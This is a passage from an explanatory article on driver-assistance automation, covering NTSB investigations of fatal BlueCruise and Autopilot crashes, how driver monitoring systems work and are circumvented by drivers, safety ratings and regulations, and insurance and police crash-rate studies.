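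Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph, the car could stop in about 23 feet under the same braking. An operator who first saw a pedestrian 243 feet ahead would have about 6 seconds to respond, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. The lower speed provides this extra time even if the operator is no more attentive, although a 26.5-second glance would still use up all of it.

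## Investigations of fatal crashes in privately owned cars

The operator in Tempe was an employee testing a prototype, but investigators have found a similar combination in cars that people buy. The automation did not respond to something in the car's path, and the driver was not attending to the road. The best-documented cases are the two BlueCruise crashes of early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles and three people died. The NTSB reconstructs both in its 2026 report, largely from data the cars recorded.

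### San Antonio

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk, which may explain why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason. The road was straight, dry and lit, and an approaching driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

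The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the center screen. The driver monitoring system, a camera on the steering column, issued a warning whenever he looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances and for 0.2 seconds after the third. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so the system gave no further warning and classified him as attentive throughout. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This counts only recorded glances, so the true figure may be higher.

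Each of the driver's last three glances at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that federal guidelines treat as the maximum for using a device in a car. The danger came from how little he saw between them, because each look at the road lasted less than half a second. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of driving and missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained one. A stopped car on a nearly empty motorway is rarer than that.

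Even an attentive driver would have had less than 12 seconds to react, because a distant car looks much the same whether it is moving or not. The main clue that it has stopped is how fast its image grows. For a car of width *W* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*, the image grows at about *Wv*/*d*² radians per second. Suppose a driver notices the growth only when it reaches 0.003 radians per second, a threshold often used in crash analysis. At 74.7 mph, the driver would then be about 140 metres from a car as wide as the Honda, 4.2 seconds before impact, when they recognized that it had stopped. Braking to a halt at 7 metres per second squared would take about 80 metres, leaving 1.8 seconds to react. Flashing hazard lights would have helped, and changing lanes takes less room than stopping. The NTSB claims only that an attentive driver could have at least begun to avoid the Honda, which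 seems right.

The driver told the police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may have believed it.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The evidence of distraction is direct, but the evidence of overreliance is weaker. The NTSB inferred overreliance because he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood the system. A driver steering by hand might also study a map to find a charger, though probably not for half of the last 30 seconds before a crash at 75 mph.

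### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 and pushed it into a Toyota. The Toyota had broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. Both men died. The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit.

The Ford's monitor warned the 23-year-old driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The monitor recorded his gaze as on the road every time, because the camera sat below the phone and could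 not detect what was blocking his view.

She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. These findings make the crash poor evidence about vigilance. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without any automation, and alcohol could account for her failure to respond even if she had been looking past the phone. The phone evidence is also incomplete, because her records show no call or text at that moment and investigators never obtained the phone to check which apps she had used.

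The NTSB named impairment and distraction in the probable cause, and again attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It reasoned that the driver had held her phone at the top of the steering wheel to avoid setting off a warning. That is possible, but it is also a convenient place to rest a phone when the car is steering.

Speed mattered at least as much as the phone. The curve of the road let drivers see the stopped cars from 524 feet away. A car travelling at 71 mph covers that distance in about 5 seconds, leaving about 2.8 seconds to react if the driver then brakes at the same firm rate as before. At 45 mph, it takes 7.9 seconds, leaving about 6.5 to react. The Ford's driver may have had less than 2.8 seconds, because another car ahead may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them shortly before the crash. That car then went out of control and hit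 the barriers. The Ford stored only two seconds of data from before the impact, so the NTSB could not tell how long the view had been clear.

### What the cars were not built to do

Neither car braked, and neither driver braked or steered. The drivers were the only real safeguard, because Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that at long range its sensors too easily mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Uber had suppressed emergency braking in its test cars for a similar reason.

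The owner's manual warns in general terms that the system has limits, but does not mention this one. Drivers may even learn the opposite from experience. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so a BlueCruise driver has probably felt the car brake smoothly behind slowing traffic many times. The driver cannot learn from this that the system treats a car differently if it was already stopped when the sensors first detected it.

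The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the car first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. There is less data from San Antonio because the main BlueCruise module saved nothing from the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why. Ford said it would not expect systems of this generation to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds.

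By September 2029, most new cars must meet a new federal standard that requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a system just good enough to meet the 62 mph requirement would have cut the impact speed in San Antonio from about 74 to 39 mph. In one analysis of past rear-end collisions, that difference reduced the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Such a system would help even if the driver remained inattentive.

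### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB made six new, non-binding recommendations. It asked Ford to change the monitor in new cars so that it adds up short glances away from the road, can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers can currently switch it off, and to limit speeding. BlueCruise has an optional function that follows the speed limit, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

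Three of the recommendations are that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, require driver monitors of the kind described above, recorders that store what the automation was doing, and automatic notification of the manufacturer after a serious crash. The sixth is that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for designing partial automation, including a maximum speed.

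The proposed monitor would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again, but he had already received two warnings in half a minute and had gone back to the screen after each. The changes to braking and speed depend less on the driver's cooperation. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, NTSB chair Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane centering because "I will get distracted."

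### Earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

Homendy also listed four earlier crashes of Teslas on Autopilot and said overreliance had played a role in each. All but the Culver City crash were fatal. The times and findings in the table are the NTSB's unless marked otherwise.

| Crash | Hazard | Time to respond | Driver | Car | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Lorry crossing the highway | At least 7 seconds (NHTSA's estimate) | Detectable force on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes on Autopilot | No warning or braking | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver inattentive through overreliance |
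| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Fire engine parked in the lane | 3 to 4 seconds after the vehicle ahead moved aside | No detectable force on the wheel for over 3 minutes | Accelerated; warned about half a second before impact | Inattention and overreliance, which Autopilot's design permitted |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Barrier where two roads divide | About 6 seconds after the car began to leave its lane | Playing a game on a phone | Steered towards the barrier and accelerated | Autopilot steered wrongly; driver distracted and overreliant |
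| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Lorry crossing the highway | Enough for an attentive driver | No detectable force on the wheel for almost 8 seconds | No warning or braking | Much the same as Williston |

Counting the two Fords, four of the six cars hit something stationary and two hit a lorry crossing their path. Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, but a lorry crossing at right angles has little speed of its own in that direction, so the system may treat it like a stationary object such as a bridge or a road sign. Stationary obstacles and crossing lorries are also rare on fast roads, so drivers do not expect them. The driver supervising the automation is therefore likely to miss the same hazards that it is worst at detecting.

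In the Mountain View crash, unlike the others, the car created the danger itself by steering out of its lane. A driver who glanced up every few seconds to check for traffic could have missed the danger, because nothing was in the car's path until it left the lane.

### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

The NTSB studies a few crashes in depth. NHTSA examined many more in an Autopilot investigation that began in 2021 with collisions at emergency scenes. In 2022 it reported on 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. None of the drivers in the eleven cars with more detailed data took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Most of the cars sounded a collision warning, but only immediately before they hit.

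NHTSA examined 956 crashes before closing its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. According to Teslarati, which quotes the agency, NHTSA set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA analyzed 143 of them in detail, and 109 had enough data to calculate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes (54 percent), and for over ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

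Drivers with more than ten seconds had ample time to respond. Five seconds leaves less margin, because at motorway speed the time left before a driver must brake is close to the average takeover time in experiments with an alarm, and most of these drivers had no early alarm. An attentive driver would still have avoided many of the 59 crashes and reduced the severity of others. The 54 percent figure does not apply to Autopilot crashes in general. NHTSA selected the 211 crashes partly because an attentive driver would have had time to respond, so it had already left out many crashes in which the hazard appeared too suddenly.

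NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had already recalled the cars to add stronger controls on driver attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

The agency opened an inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024 after the two Ford crashes, and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can precede a recall. In October 2024 it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened a second investigation into reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. The low-visibility crashes may also be harder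 to judge than the earlier ones, because glare that blinds a camera might also keep an attentive driver from seeing the hazard.

### Why crashes cannot show how well drivers supervise

Investigators see the errors that drivers failed to catch. When a driver notices that the car isn't slowing and brakes in time, there is no crash and usually no report. We should therefore expect nearly every crash file to describe an inattentive driver, even if drivers supervise very well.

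Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars with automation engaged approach 100,000 stopped vehicles without detecting them. Drivers are attentive 99 percent of the time, and when attentive they crash once in 1,000 approaches. When inattentive, they crash half the time. There would be 99 crashes with attentive drivers and 500 with inattentive ones. Investigators would find an inattentive driver in 83 percent of the crashes, although drivers had caught 99.4 percent of the errors. If drivers were attentive only 90 percent of the time, the crash files would look similar, but there would be about 5,100 crashes instead of 599. Investigators would need to know how many errors the cars had made to tell the two cases apart.

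The files also cannot show whether automation made the drivers inattentive, since people driving without it also hit stopped cars while looking at their phones. The investigations provide stronger evidence of what happened in each car, such as the record of the San Antonio driver's glances, than of what he would have done without BlueCruise.

Investigators do not see all the crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes that happen within 30 seconds of Level 2 automation being in use, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. By December 2025 Ford had reported 35 incidents, while Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total. NTSB investigators suggest that most of this difference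 is probably due to how the companies learn of crashes. Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while Ford's data programs were not designed to identify crashes. Without Ford's help, the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either the San Antonio or the Philadelphia crash.

Better recorders would reveal more crashes but would only partly capture the errors that drivers catch. Although a car can log every time its driver brakes or steers against the automation, it cannot record whether it would have braked by itself half a second later.

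## Driver monitoring systems and whether they keep drivers attentive

A driver monitoring system uses sensors to judge whether a driver is attentive, and warns the driver if not. The system in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio classified its driver as attentive right up to the crash. These systems change what drivers do with their hands and eyes, at least for a few seconds around a warning, but the evidence that they make people better supervisors is much weaker.

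### What the sensors detect

The oldest method is a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. It cannot distinguish a still hand from no hand, so it triggers warnings for drivers who are holding the wheel. It also registers force from any source, so a driver can satisfy it with a knee or a weight hung on the rim. IIHS now includes an attached weight in its tests. The NTSB pressed six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method and classed one company's response as unacceptable.

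Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim detect contact electrically, so they register a hand even when it is still. But they may register a resting fingertip as readily as a firm grip, and neither kind of wheel sensor monitors the driver's eyes, so a driver can keep one hand on the wheel while reading a phone held in the other.

Cameras address that problem in two ways. Some systems estimate head pose, the direction the face is pointing, which works even when sunglasses hide the eyes but can miss a driver who looks down at their lap while barely moving their head. Other systems track eye gaze, which catches the downward look but fails if the camera cannot see the eyes. Gaze tracking also gives direction but not distance, which is why BlueCruise counted looking at a phone at the top of the wheel as looking at the road.

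Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study by IIHS and MIT, that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. The sensors measure where the driver's hands and eyes are, and the car infers attention from that. Some drivers on the Volvo test track hit an object they were looking at, and even a perfect gaze tracker would have classified them as attentive. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional lapses, such as mind-wandering, and a camera is much better suited to detecting deliberate misuse.

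Driver monitoring systems can also miss drowsiness and drunkenness. Ford designed the Mach-E's monitor to detect only distraction. A separate Ford feature checks for drowsiness based on how the driver steers, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

### From a timer to a stopped car

Most systems start a timer when the driver appears to disengage, and the warnings become stronger as it runs. The table compares two warning sequences, as the NTSB and Mueller et al. describe them.

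| Step | BlueCruise, hands-free (2022 Ford Mach-E) | Autopilot (2020 Tesla Model 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Eyes off the road for 5 seconds | No turning force on the wheel, for a period that varies |
| First warning | Message on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking there | Icon, message and flashing blue light on the central screen, with no sound |
| Stronger warnings | Chime after 3 more seconds if the first warning was silent, then continuous sound and vibration | One tone, usually after about 15 seconds, then two tones |
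| Last resort | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines | Continuous tone, slowdown, and no Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel. In that mode, the car checks for steering torque as well and gives its first hands-off warning after 15 seconds without any.

Designers make the first warnings gentle because a loud alarm can annoy an attentive driver or startle an inattentive one into swerving. But a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see a silent message. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 metres in the 15 seconds before Autopilot's first tone, and the warning timer does not start as soon as the driver lets go.

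Slowing down makes any collision less severe and puts physical pressure on a driver who is ignoring the alerts. Most cars keep steering while they slow, because the driver is evidently not steering. The car can still end up nearly stationary in a live motorway lane, which is the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit, so some cars also call for help.

A lockout prevents the driver from using the automation again, usually until the next trip. IIHS surveyed owners of Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla systems, of which only Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot had lockouts. Unlike an alarm, a lockout still penalizes the driver after the moment has passed, so it has the best chance of discouraging deliberate misuse.

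### A month of Autopilot's reminders

To find out how people adapt to these sequences, Mueller and colleagues lent a Model 3 for a month to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each had an hour and a half of training. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that judged attention by steering torque alone. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Ninety-eight percent of the warnings ended at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. Seventy-two escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

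Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and how to stop its warnings. They usually nudged the wheel, in 3 percent of cases with a knee or another body part, and sometimes flicked a control on it.

The modest rise in first-stage warnings seems to combine a large rise in warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel and a fall in false alarms. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of warnings, so most warnings were false alarms. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43 percent. Multiplying these shares by the warning rates suggests that warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while false alarms fell from about 210 to 142. These estimates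 are rough because the video did not show the hands in nearly a fifth of cases and some people drove far more than others.

Drivers also did more of what the reminders were supposed to prevent. Over the month, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel between ten seconds before a first-stage warning and ten seconds after it grew by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen grew by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Once a warning ended, people who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than they had in the first week. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, blamed the training that the car provides, saying people had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

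The warnings drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the central screen, where the message appeared. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before a first-stage warning, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. This kind of torque-based reminder therefore slightly reduces attention to the road and does not increase it in the next ten seconds.

Mueller and colleagues are more positive about the stronger measures. They conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter serious misuse, because nine of the 16 lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the fourth. But one person accounted for 12 of the lockouts, and part of the improvement was probably people learning how the sensor worked. In eight of the nine cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was on the wheel when the sequence began. Some of these drivers may have thought they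 were complying, not realizing they needed to turn the wheel. Two of them tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after being locked out, which also suggests confusion. Inattention certainly played a part too, because drivers spent about half of the ten seconds before an escalated warning on something unrelated to driving.

The study had no comparison group driving without reminders, and it examined behavior only around the warnings, so it cannot show whether the drivers would have been even less attentive without any warnings. The Volvo trial doesn't answer this question either. Its third group had improved attention reminders, according to IIHS, and was still the most distracted, but it also differed from the other groups in several other ways.

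### How the safeguards scored

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of partial driving automation safeguards to push carmakers to strengthen them. Of the 14 systems rated, only Teammate on the Lexus LS was acceptable, while two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, they also had the driver hold a foam block about the size of a phone. A system should not switch on in these conditions, and should issue an alert if it is already running. None of the 14 systems passed every test. The BMW system did not react when the camera or the driver's face was covered, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera.

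To earn top marks from IIHS for reminders, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as light and sound, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third kind or begin slowing by 20 seconds. A separate category for emergencies required the car to begin slowing by 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the system. Teammate gave its first audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began slowing after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. Only General Motors met all the emergency requirements.

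A poor overall rating did not always mean poor monitoring. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates BlueCruise good for reminders and acceptable for monitoring, but poor for safety features, which covers seat belts and emergency braking. The two fatal crashes involved the model IIHS tested and happened less than three weeks before it published the ratings. In the IIHS reminder test, the driver deliberately looked away for a long time, and BlueCruise responded promptly. The San Antonio driver's last glances were short, so the good reminder score does not apply to his case. The test in which the driver held a foam block was more revealing, because BlueCruise failed to notice that the driver's hands were full.

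The ratings compare designs but do not measure whether owners of better-rated cars watch the road more. They are also going out of date. IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall, and in January 2026 the table still listed only the original 14 systems. Consumer Reports runs its own ratings, and the NTSB notes that the two organizations sometimes disagreed about the same car.

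The safeguard rating does not count towards IIHS's main safety award, so carmakers have less incentive to improve their scores. The award's criteria cover crash protection, headlights and crash avoidance (IIHS, 2026). Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award* (2026) reports a plan to add driver attention monitoring soon, but IIHS has said that speed assistance will be the first technology addressing risky behavior to enter the criteria, with ratings from 2027.

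### Choosing the glance threshold

Carmakers could warn sooner, but drivers also look away for good reasons, such as checking their speed or the route. As an invented example, suppose a driver makes 300 such glances an hour, with a median length of 0.8 seconds, and 40 distracted glances an hour, with a median of 2 seconds. Both kinds follow lognormal distributions (with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 on the log scale, respectively), so some glances last much longer than the median. The table compares three thresholds for how long a single glance can last before the system warns the driver.

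| Warn after | Distracted glances caught per hour | Distracted glances missed per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 20 | 19 | 49 percent |
| 3 seconds | 11 | 29 | 4 | 27 percent |
| 5 seconds | 4 | 36 | 0.3 | 8 percent |

With a five-second threshold, the driver almost never gets a needless warning, but the car misses nine in ten distracted glances. A two-second threshold catches half of them but gives the driver a false alarm about every three minutes. In signal detection terms, moving the threshold changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. Catching more distraction without more false alarms requires better evidence, such as whether the driver is holding a phone or how much they have looked away over the past half minute.

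Besides irritating drivers, a false alarm may lead them to dismiss the next warning or stop using the system, and with a design like Autopilot's it pulls their eyes to a screen. Still, carmakers may be able to warn drivers more than they think. Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* reports that, in IIHS's survey of regular users, most owners who had received reminders found them helpful, though a slim majority of those who had been locked out found that irritating. The survey would have missed anyone who had stopped using the system because of the warnings.

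At the end of the San Antonio drive, the longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, too short to reach any single-glance threshold in the table. Whether a system would have caught this behavior depends on how its timer resets. On the Mach-E, a 0.2-second look at the road was usually enough to reset the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up and repeat this indefinitely, with their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time, and never get a warning.

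### What regulators and testers require

Euro NCAP, the European body that publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a rule against such patterns. According to the NTSB's summary of its October 2025 protocol, a car can earn top ratings only if it warns the driver after a single look away of more than 3 seconds, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The car must also detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone high on the steering wheel.

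Under these rules, both of the earlier warnings in San Antonio would have come at least two seconds sooner. The driver might also have received another warning in the last few seconds, depending on whether he had looked at the road for two full seconds in between. But drivers can learn this pattern too. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2 would stay within the limits, as the NTSB describes them, with eyes off the road 59 percent of the time. That is a real improvement on 96 percent, mainly because a driver can notice a good deal in two seconds.

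The legal requirements are less demanding than Euro NCAP's.

| Rule | What prompts a warning | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | Eyes away for at most 5 seconds; the car also checks the hands | In force since September 2024 in countries that apply it |
| EU distraction warning | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h | All new vehicles since July 2026 |
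| China's Level 2 standard | Hands off the wheel or eyes off the road | Draft published in September 2025, for new models from 2027 |

The UN regulation for Level 2 systems requires escalating warnings, followed by a controlled stop if the driver never responds. It also requires the car to disable the system for the rest of the trip after repeated or prolonged inattention. The EU rule applies whether or not the automation is on. It focuses on downward glances, so it is better suited to catching drivers who look at a phone in their lap than those who look at one propped up in front of them.

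The United States has no such standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one. SAE showed little interest, so NHTSA continued alone and presented early research results in November 2025. American buyers may still benefit from the European rules if carmakers fit the same hardware everywhere, but the software can differ by market.

None of these rules requires a check that drivers understand what the car will do. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, cites another study besides the Volvo experiments in which drivers who trusted the system too much saw a hazard and did not intervene. Requiring drivers to look at the road for longer gives them a better chance of noticing a stopped car, but it does not correct a belief that their own car will brake for it.

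Some carmakers try to keep the driver busy instead of watching for idleness. Cooperative steering lets the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the automation off. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering centered the car less precisely but improved driver engagement, which fits the underload account of vigilance. IIHS gives credit for cooperative steering, and in its 2024 tests only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off lane centering when the driver steered.

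### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 shows how hard it is for a regulator to enforce attention. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were engaged while letting them use the system almost anywhere. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the recall covered 2,031,220 cars in the United States and that Tesla responded with a software update that added warnings. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used the steering function away from controlled-access highways. It also suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

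In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Its own tests had raised concerns, and it soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard is least likely to reach the drivers who most need it, because those who want to look away can decline it.

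The 20 crashes are weaker evidence that the recall failed than they seem, because even a successful remedy would leave some crashes among some two million cars in less than five months. To judge the recall, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update. Counts of warnings would be hard to interpret without video. In the month-long study, for example, escalated warnings fell by nearly two-thirds even though drivers took their hands off the wheel more.

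In 2024, after the study, Tesla stopped requiring drivers using Full Self-Driving to nudge the wheel regularly, as long as the cabin camera could see their eyes. This should prevent many false alarms like those that were common in the study's first week, and gaze is a better measure of attention than torque on the wheel. But in December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the newest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving remains illegal in most US states.

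Varying the threshold with traffic makes some sense, but traffic doesn't predict the car's own errors, such as the steering error in Mountain View.

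## Crash rates with supervised automation

Crash rates can show whether a car and its supervising driver crash less often together than the driver would alone. Driver monitoring data, such as where the driver looked, cannot show this. The two could crash less often together even if the driver supervises badly, provided the car makes few serious errors or prevents enough of the driver's own. So far, crash rates show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm from partial automation, largely because independent researchers rarely know when drivers had it switched on.

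### A fair comparison

Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking as well. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by up to half. Anyone who compares cars that have both lane centering and emergency braking with cars that have neither will credit lane centering with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented. A fair test compares cars of the same model with and without lane centering, all equipped with emergency braking and driven on the same roads by similar drivers.

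The choice of roads can distort the result just as badly. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10 percent of the crashes. A system used only on interstates would therefore have about 2.6 times as many miles per crash as the average for all driving, even if it had no effect on safety.

Partial automation also has limited potential to reduce crashes. The crashes it is best suited to prevent, rear-end collisions and unintentional lane departures on interstates, made up only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021. If drivers used it for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3 percent of all crashes, and emergency braking would prevent some of those anyway.

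### Insurance claims for BMWs and Nissans

BMW sold four packages of features, each adding something to the one before, which allowed a nearly fair test. In *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with each package against claims for similar cars with none. The study covered about 8 million insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year each) and adjusted for the driver's age, gender and marital status, among other things. The table gives the change in how often owners filed claims, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

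| Package | Damage to other people's property | Damage to the owner's car |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane warnings | +2.7 percent (−4.7 to +10.7) | +1.2 percent (−3.5 to +6.1) |
| The same, plus emergency braking | −12.8 percent (−15.8 to −9.6) | −7.0 percent (−8.9 to −5.1) |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7 percent (−34.8 to −13.0) | −6.7 percent (−13.6 to +0.7) |
| The same, plus lane centering and an alert for crossing traffic | −25.0 percent (−28.8 to −21.0) | −8.6 percent (−11.2 to −5.9) |

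The full package shows a large reduction compared with a car with no features, but almost all of that reduction was already there without lane centering. Even the apparent gain from cruise control is doubtful, because Cicchino later learned that BMW had fitted better emergency braking to the cars with cruise control. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar and worked at any speed, whereas on some models without cruise control, emergency braking worked only up to 35 mph.

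The comparison also can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, because cars with cruise control but no lane centering made up less than 1 percent of the sample. If the last two estimates in the property column are independent, the data are compatible with lane centering changing claims by anywhere from a 15 percent fall to a 16 percent rise.

HLDI's results for the Nissan Rogue changed as more data came in. HLDI (2019) said early evidence indicated that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was "preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses". The 2021 update did not confirm this. According to IIHS (2024), property damage claims were 8 percent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and neither cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist lowered them further.

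Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of how supervised automation affects crash rates. Claims data doesn't include the type of road, and many claims are for low-speed scrapes that a system designed for motorways could not prevent.

### Police-reported crashes

Cicchino, of IIHS, looked for a benefit that the claims data might have missed. She selected police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender.

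The table compares cars with partial automation to cars of the same make with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature (emergency braking for rear-end crashes, automatic lane-departure prevention for the others). A ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer crashes per mile. The table omits BMW's rear-end crashes because of the difference in emergency braking.

| Car and type of crash | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
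|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

On limited-access roads (motorways and similar), both kinds of crash were about a quarter less frequent in cars with ProPILOT Assist. Cicchino did not credit the system with the reduction, because the difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle.

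Headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights, and the gap in lane departures on limited-access roads was widest in the dark, at 43 percent. IIHS says that such headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent. They would matter less in rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has lights of its own. The people who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

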